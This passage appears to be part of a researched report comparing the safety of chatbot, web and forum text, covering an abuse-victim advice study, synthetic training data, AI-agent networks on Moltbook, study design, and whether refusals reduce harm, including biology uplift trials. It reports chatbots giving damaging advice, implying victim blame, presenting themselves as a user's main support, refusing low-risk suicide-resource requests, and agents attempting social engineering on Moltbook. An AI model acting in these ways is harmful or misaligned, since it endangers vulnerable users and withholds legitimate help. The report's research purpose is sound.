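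Checking whether advice was safe required human judgment, so the researchers did this only for the 50 questions that the chatbots had answered. They wrote a reference answer to each question, and two coders assigned one of five labels to each relevant page or thread and each chatbot reply. The coders labeled a text as damaging guidance if it recommended, without suitable precautions, something that could increase the danger, destroy evidence or alert the abuser. This label overrode the others, so a text with one such recommendation received it even if the rest of the advice was good.

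| Label | Web pages | Reddit threads | Chatbot replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully matched the reference answer | 7.8% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Correct but incomplete | 48.1% | 63.3% | 44.8% |
| Contradicted the reference answer | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| No substantive technical advice | 25.1% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Damaging guidance | 17.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |

The coders judged 30 Reddit threads and 250 chatbot replies. The study's stated number of web pages is 236, but its percentages fit 231. One page included advice to delete a harasser's voicemails, which victims might need as evidence. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth all suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without addressing the risk of renewed contact.

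### How much the rates differ

The chatbots had the highest rate of damaging guidance, but the samples are too small to show that they are the most dangerous source. Tabassum and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for each chatbot with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of replies and z is 1.96.

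| Chatbot, 50 replies each | Damaging guidance | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 15.9–39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24% | 14.3–37.4% |
| Ruth | 20% | 11.2–33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 8.3–28.5% |
| HopeChat | 12% | 5.6–23.8% |

They gave no intervals for the web pages or threads. The same formula gives about 13% to 23% for web pages, 5% to 30% for Reddit threads and 15% to 25% for all the chatbot replies together. The true uncertainty is probably greater because the formula treats every text as independent, but the five chatbots answered the same 50 questions, and several pages about one question can repeat the same bad advice.

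The ranking also depends on whether one counts all texts or only those that gave substantive advice. Texts without such advice can hardly contain a damaging step, so it makes sense to look at the others separately. But someone deciding where to ask for help may care more about the share of all questions that lead to damaging guidance.

| Way of counting damaging guidance | Web search | Reddit | Chatbots |
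| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all texts judged | 17.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Share of texts with substantive advice | 23.1% | 16.0% | 22.9% |
| Share of the 50 questions | 22% | 8% | 19.6%, averaged over the five chatbots |

Among texts that give substantive advice, harmful advice is almost equally common in web pages and chatbot answers. Web search does slightly worse than the chatbots when the count is by question, because harmful pages appeared in the results for 11 of the 50 questions. Reddit does best partly because 20 of the 50 questions had no relevant thread for the coders to judge.

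HopeChat's low rate of damaging guidance has a similar explanation. More than half of its replies gave no substantive technical advice, and only 6% contained steps that a victim could follow, compared with 88% of Gemini's. Yet Gemini's rate of damaging guidance was only slightly higher. HopeChat would score better on a measure that ignores usefulness, just as a model that refuses everything scores better on a plain count of harmful replies.

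The conditions also differed between the sources. Reddit commenters could read the victim's whole story, while the chatbots received only a short question, which may have left out details that affected safety. Most web pages were not written in reply to the victim. The coders judged every chatbot reply but only the relevant web pages and threads. They could also easily tell Reddit threads from chatbot replies, so their opinions of either might have affected the labels.

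The coders agreed well on Reddit threads, with a kappa of 0.88, but less well on chatbot replies (0.60) and web pages (0.48). They settled their disagreements by discussion. Even so, the remaining uncertainty in the web page rate could easily be larger than the 2.3-point gap between web pages and chatbots.

### Rudeness and other risks

More than 20% of the questions with Reddit comments had at least one comment that Perspective API flagged as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive. One thread had 31 flagged comments. Threads had about seven comments on average, so if flagged comments were spread randomly across threads, a rate of about 3% per comment would put at least one in about a fifth of threads. Perspective API can also flag comments that only describe abuse, which matters on a forum about stalking.

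The researchers didn't run this test on the chatbots. The chatbots' replies would probably have scored well, since the coders rarely found explicit bias in them, but a polite reply can still hurt. When asked about hidden cameras and trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched could be a sign of a mental health condition, and then addressed the safety concern. HopeChat implied that a victim might be partly to blame if an ex-partner found their new Reddit account.

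Web search carried a different risk. For 65.5% of the questions, at least one page contained a link that two or more security tools had flagged, most often for phishing. This doesn't mean that the pages themselves were malicious or that anyone followed the links.

Tabassum and colleagues warn against ranking the three sources by overall safety, because they measured some risks in only one source. A victim might get a hostile comment on Reddit, a bad link from a search or a confident but dangerous instruction from a chatbot. Their results are still good evidence against the general claim that generated text is safer, at least for the chatbots and questions they tested.

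Models did better than generalist doctors in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Both studies can be right, since a model may outperform a doctor at one task and do no better than a web page at another.

### Synthetic and web-scraped training data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. This allows a much larger comparison, because one classifier can grade entire collections of generated and scraped text. However, *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually judge synthetic data by how well a model performs after training on it. They have paid less attention to grading the data directly.

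*It's All Training* (September 2026), a paper from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, introduces SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of text that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers used an automatic annotator called Propella-1 to score SYNTH and several other collections for safety and integrity (how complete and technically sound each document is). SYNTH scored at the top on both, above the collections scraped from the wider web. The researchers present this result in a chart without numerical rates.

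Only FineWiki, a collection of Wikipedia articles, did as well as SYNTH. This suggests that the choice of source mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the text. Wikipedia's editors had already removed most of the abuse and spam, and the models started from what was left. Both collections scored so close to the maximum that the test could have missed a difference in safety between them.

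The annotator may also have favoured SYNTH. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) report in *propella-1* that they trained it mainly on labels from commercial language models and tested it on 3,000 documents against labels from Gemini 3 Pro. They had no human labels for the test, and they warn that the models could share the same errors. Language models also tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own, and another Gemini model wrote the examples that PleIAs used to train SYNTH's generators.

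Rare harmful documents may have been a further weakness. The commercial models' filters blocked the labelling of some problematic documents, so Idahl and colleagues labelled a small number by hand. PleIAs checked SYNTH's educational value with a second classifier, using 100 documents from each collection, but did not do the same for safety.

Even a perfect safety score for SYNTH would apply only to text made by its method. Models can write abuse when someone tries to get it from them, although Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, found that models use a narrower range of insults than people do.

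### Social networks of AI agents

On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, models write posts and comments to one another instead of answering a user, so it is easier to compare with Reddit or Facebook than a chatbot is. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents wrote there over nine days for *Agents in the Wild*.

The study found that 28.7% of the content touched on safety-related themes. This share would include harmless posts, such as one warning other agents about a scam, so it does not measure the rate of harmful text. Favourable statements about humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1, which fits the expectation that tuned models write politely.

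Adversarial posts, however, received six times as much engagement as normal ones. If 1% of posts were adversarial, they would attract about 5.7% of all engagement. A low share of harmful posts could therefore understate how much agents on the platform engage with them, as it can on a human network.

Moltbook's weak moderation also affects the comparison. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a downvote system that barely works and reports no evidence of agents enforcing community norms, so posts on Moltbook are close to raw text. The paper studies toxicity on a five-level scale, starting from 44,376 posts labelled by two human experts. Comparing the toxicity of Moltbook posts with Facebook's prevalence would put the agents at a disadvantage, because Facebook has already removed some of its users' worst posts.

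*The Moltbook Files* (2026) attributes the agents' agreeable tone to preference training and contrasts it with human networks, where negativity often gets a response. It adds that a strong enough system prompt could override this tone. The same agents might therefore sound very different if their owners told them to start arguments.

The agents may also have had few occasions to quarrel. In *Agents in the Wild*, only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal, and 88.8% of comments were shallow. People often become abusive during arguments, which require participants to keep replying to each other. A network where agents seldom do this can't show how they would behave in a long dispute.

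A friendly tone does not rule out manipulation either. Social engineering, or tricking a target into doing something unsafe, made up 31.9% of the attacks the study identified on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore classifies malicious behaviour on the platform instead of focusing on topics or toxicity.

### How to make a fair comparison

A fair test would start with a random sample of tasks that both people and models do, such as answering a customer's complaint or advising a stranger on a forum. The people and the models would receive the same information and length limit. The human writers should be the people whom the model might replace. For a medical helpline, they should be its nurses, since almost any competent model would look good compared with random Reddit users.

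Researchers would collect all the texts before moderators or filters removed any. They would then strip out names and formatting, shuffle the texts and give them to raters who don't know who wrote what. Raters may still recognise a chatbot's style, so they should also guess whether a person or a model wrote each text. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

Researchers should score all the texts with the same rubric, which should cover dangerous omissions as well as dangerous statements and record severity separately. They should also report how often each model and human writer declined to help.

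The test would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent texts. For rates of 17.3% and 19.6%, the ones for web pages and chatbots in the abuse study, that is about 4,500 texts per group. For rare harms, even a twofold difference is hard to detect. Telling 0.27% from 0.54% would take about 8,700 texts per group.

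Adding a helpful-only version of the model would show how much its safeguards contribute. If that version also wrote fewer harmful texts than people did, the advantage would have come from something else, such as the model's knowledge or its training to be polite.

Several studies have used parts of this design. Tabassum and colleagues used the same questions and one definition of damaging guidance, but the writers had different information and the coders could recognise the sources. Draelos and colleagues hid the chatbots' identities from the doctors who graded them, but included no answers written by people. Williams and colleagues drew a large sample from ordinary use, but also had no human writing for comparison. None of these studies gave people and models the same everyday writing tasks and had blind raters grade all the results under one safety policy. None included a version of the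 model without safeguards.

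## What a refusal changes when the material is already published

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a lock produces no harmful text, but the person who asked can watch a video instead. Refusals can therefore reduce harmful text by much more than they reduce harm. The difference depends on what people do after a refusal, which researchers have rarely measured. The closest evidence comes from trials that gave one group of people a model and another group only the internet. In some tasks the model made no detectable difference, and in others it more than tripled the success rate.

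### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), during a debate over whether companies should let anyone download their models. They define marginal risk as the additional risk of intentional misuse from downloadable models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. If a model only repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia, its marginal risk is close to zero.

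Their method for assessing a particular threat has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how great the risk already is without the models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. The dangers may still have been real, but the studies had not shown how much the models added to them. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

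The 2024 paper also works through two examples. It rates the marginal risk as low for finding software security flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use models too. It rates the risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce.

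The low rating for software flaws may no longer hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes improved hacking abilities in AI systems and growing evidence of their use in real attacks.

### How much harm a refusal prevents

Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with something harmful, and each would do the same amount of damage with its help. The model refuses them all. If 70 of them find an equally good source and go ahead, the refusals prevent at most 30% of the damage. They prevent less if some of the other 30 do some damage using a worse source.

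Let s be the share of refused people who turn to another source, and let e be the damage they then do, relative to what they would have done with the model's help. If everyone else gives up, the share of harm that the refusals prevent is

1 − s × e

With s at 70% and e at 1, refusals prevent 30% of the harm. If the other source is half as useful, e is 0.5 and they prevent 65%. The other source can also be worse than the model's reply would have been, as when someone in distress ends up on a forum that encourages self-harm. If e is 1.5, the result is −5%, which means the refusals slightly increase harm.

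The 70% figure is invented, and the real share surely varies by topic. Someone acting on impulse may give up after one refusal, while someone who has planned an attack for months will probably keep looking. If the most persistent people are also the most dangerous, refusals can stop many people and still prevent little harm.

### What a model adds to a published source

People who dismiss refusals because "it's all on the internet anyway" assume that e is close to 1. Bengio and colleagues accept that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already online, but report that models let novices find and interpret it faster than internet searches alone would. A model can combine scattered sources, translate them for someone who couldn't otherwise read them, adapt the result to the user's circumstances and help work out what went wrong. In one test they cite, OpenAI's o3 outperformed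 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

A fraudster can copy a sample scam letter from the web, but that is a poor substitute for a model that can cheaply write thousands of different letters, each tailored to its victim. However, some defences work regardless of who wrote the text. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which can detect phishing messages from both people and models.

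### Trials against an internet-only group

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt, without any teaching, laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them.

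Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%, so this comparison is nearly useless on its own. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each task. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to show than to describe.

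*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. Its 57 novices answered correctly about 5% of the time with only the internet and over 17% of the time with models. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate because it reports a ratio of odds.

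The models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for it, so nobody needed a model to find it. The marginal-risk argument predicts this result, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests. Across all the tasks, the models seem to have helped most by correcting major errors, which a published paper can't do.

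These trials give a rough estimate of s × e. If every refused person carries on with the internet alone, the share of harm that remains is the success rate without models divided by the success rate with them.

| Trial and task | Internet only | With models | Share that remains without models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 127% |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 80% |
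| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | pooled estimate | pooled estimate | 70% (range 38–135%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, all computer tasks | about 5% | over 17% | about 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 109% |

The pooled laboratory estimate happens to match the invented 70%. Taking the models away would have prevented about 30% of successes on a typical laboratory task and about 70% on the computer tasks. The figures above 100% mean that the internet group did better, which could easily be due to chance. These percentages apply to harmful tasks only if success at harmless tasks predicts success at harmful ones. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, two steps that Hong and colleagues left out of their trial.

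Neither trial measured the effect of refusals, which would require a third group using a model that refused to help. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers. In the computer trial, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so those safeguards evidently left much of the benefit in place. Both trials used models from 2025, and the benefit is probably greater now that much more capable models have appeared.

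The knowledge inside a model doesn't always reach the user, though. Nature Asia describes a trial in which Adam Mahdi, Adam Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess. Some used one of three models, including GPT-4o, while a control group used their usual resources, such as a search engine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that the models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A novice may likewise be unable to use all the dangerous knowledge that remains in a model under its safeguards.

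### When the other source is another model

A refused user can also try a different chatbot, or download a model whose safeguards someone has removed. Developers have begun to take this into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls marginal risk a generally sensible approach, but notes that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer judges its model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial" compared with an open model that people can already download.

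How much a model appears to add can depend on the baseline. It may add a great deal to what people could do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they could do with models released a month earlier. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5%, it rises by 63% in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single release looks important. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the practice as especially risky for open models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

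Similarly, the value of one company's refusals depends on what other companies do. If three companies' models could all give the same help, any one company's refusals change little. If all three refuse, the user has no equally good alternative, and e falls.

Open models limit how long such joint restraint can work. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and open models' safeguards are easier to remove. So when a leading model refuses to help with a task only the newest models can do, the refusal may provide only months of protection, though that could still be enough time to fix a software flaw.

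### Where a distressed person goes next

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Their reasons included lack of access to a professional and fear of burdening other people. Those obstacles remain if the chatbot refuses to talk. Giving the number of a crisis line may not be enough either. Crisis lines reduce the immediate risk for people who call them, but few people call when they see the number without context.

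Refusing the wrong requests can also block useful help. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes tests in which ChatGPT often declined low-risk requests, such as one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, but often answered questions about how lethal different methods are. A systematic review, *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, reports that some models abruptly ended high-risk conversations, leaving users feeling abandoned. The review does not report what those users did next, such as whether they called a friend or found a worse website.

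A safe completion can keep the person talking to a chatbot that discourages self-harm, but that isn't always enough. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot suggested such help at first, but Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always repeated the suggestion through all ten.

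Chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could keep a person away from human help. Repeating the advice is also a limited remedy, since only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which approach leads more people to seek help. It also tested the models without a system prompt.

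### Which harms the argument fits

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when the user wants information that a published source already gives in full, such as the text of an extremist manifesto. It is weaker when the user needs help applying the information, as in a laboratory, or wants new text for a specific purpose, such as a threatening letter to a former partner. The user could write that letter unaided, but a model might make it more frightening or write a new one every day.

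The argument that a refusal makes little difference when the material is already published doesn't apply to abuse aimed at the user. If a chatbot tells a teenager that nobody would miss them, the harm happens when the teenager reads it. Equally cruel sentences are easy to find online, but the teenager wasn't looking for one and wouldn't have searched for one if the chatbot had answered kindly.

The case is also different when a user wants good advice and gets bad advice. A parent who gets the wrong dose of a medicine from a chatbot might have got a wrong dose from a web page or a forum too, so the comparison with other sources still matters. But the parent wanted the right dose, so a refusal would help only if the next source were more accurate.
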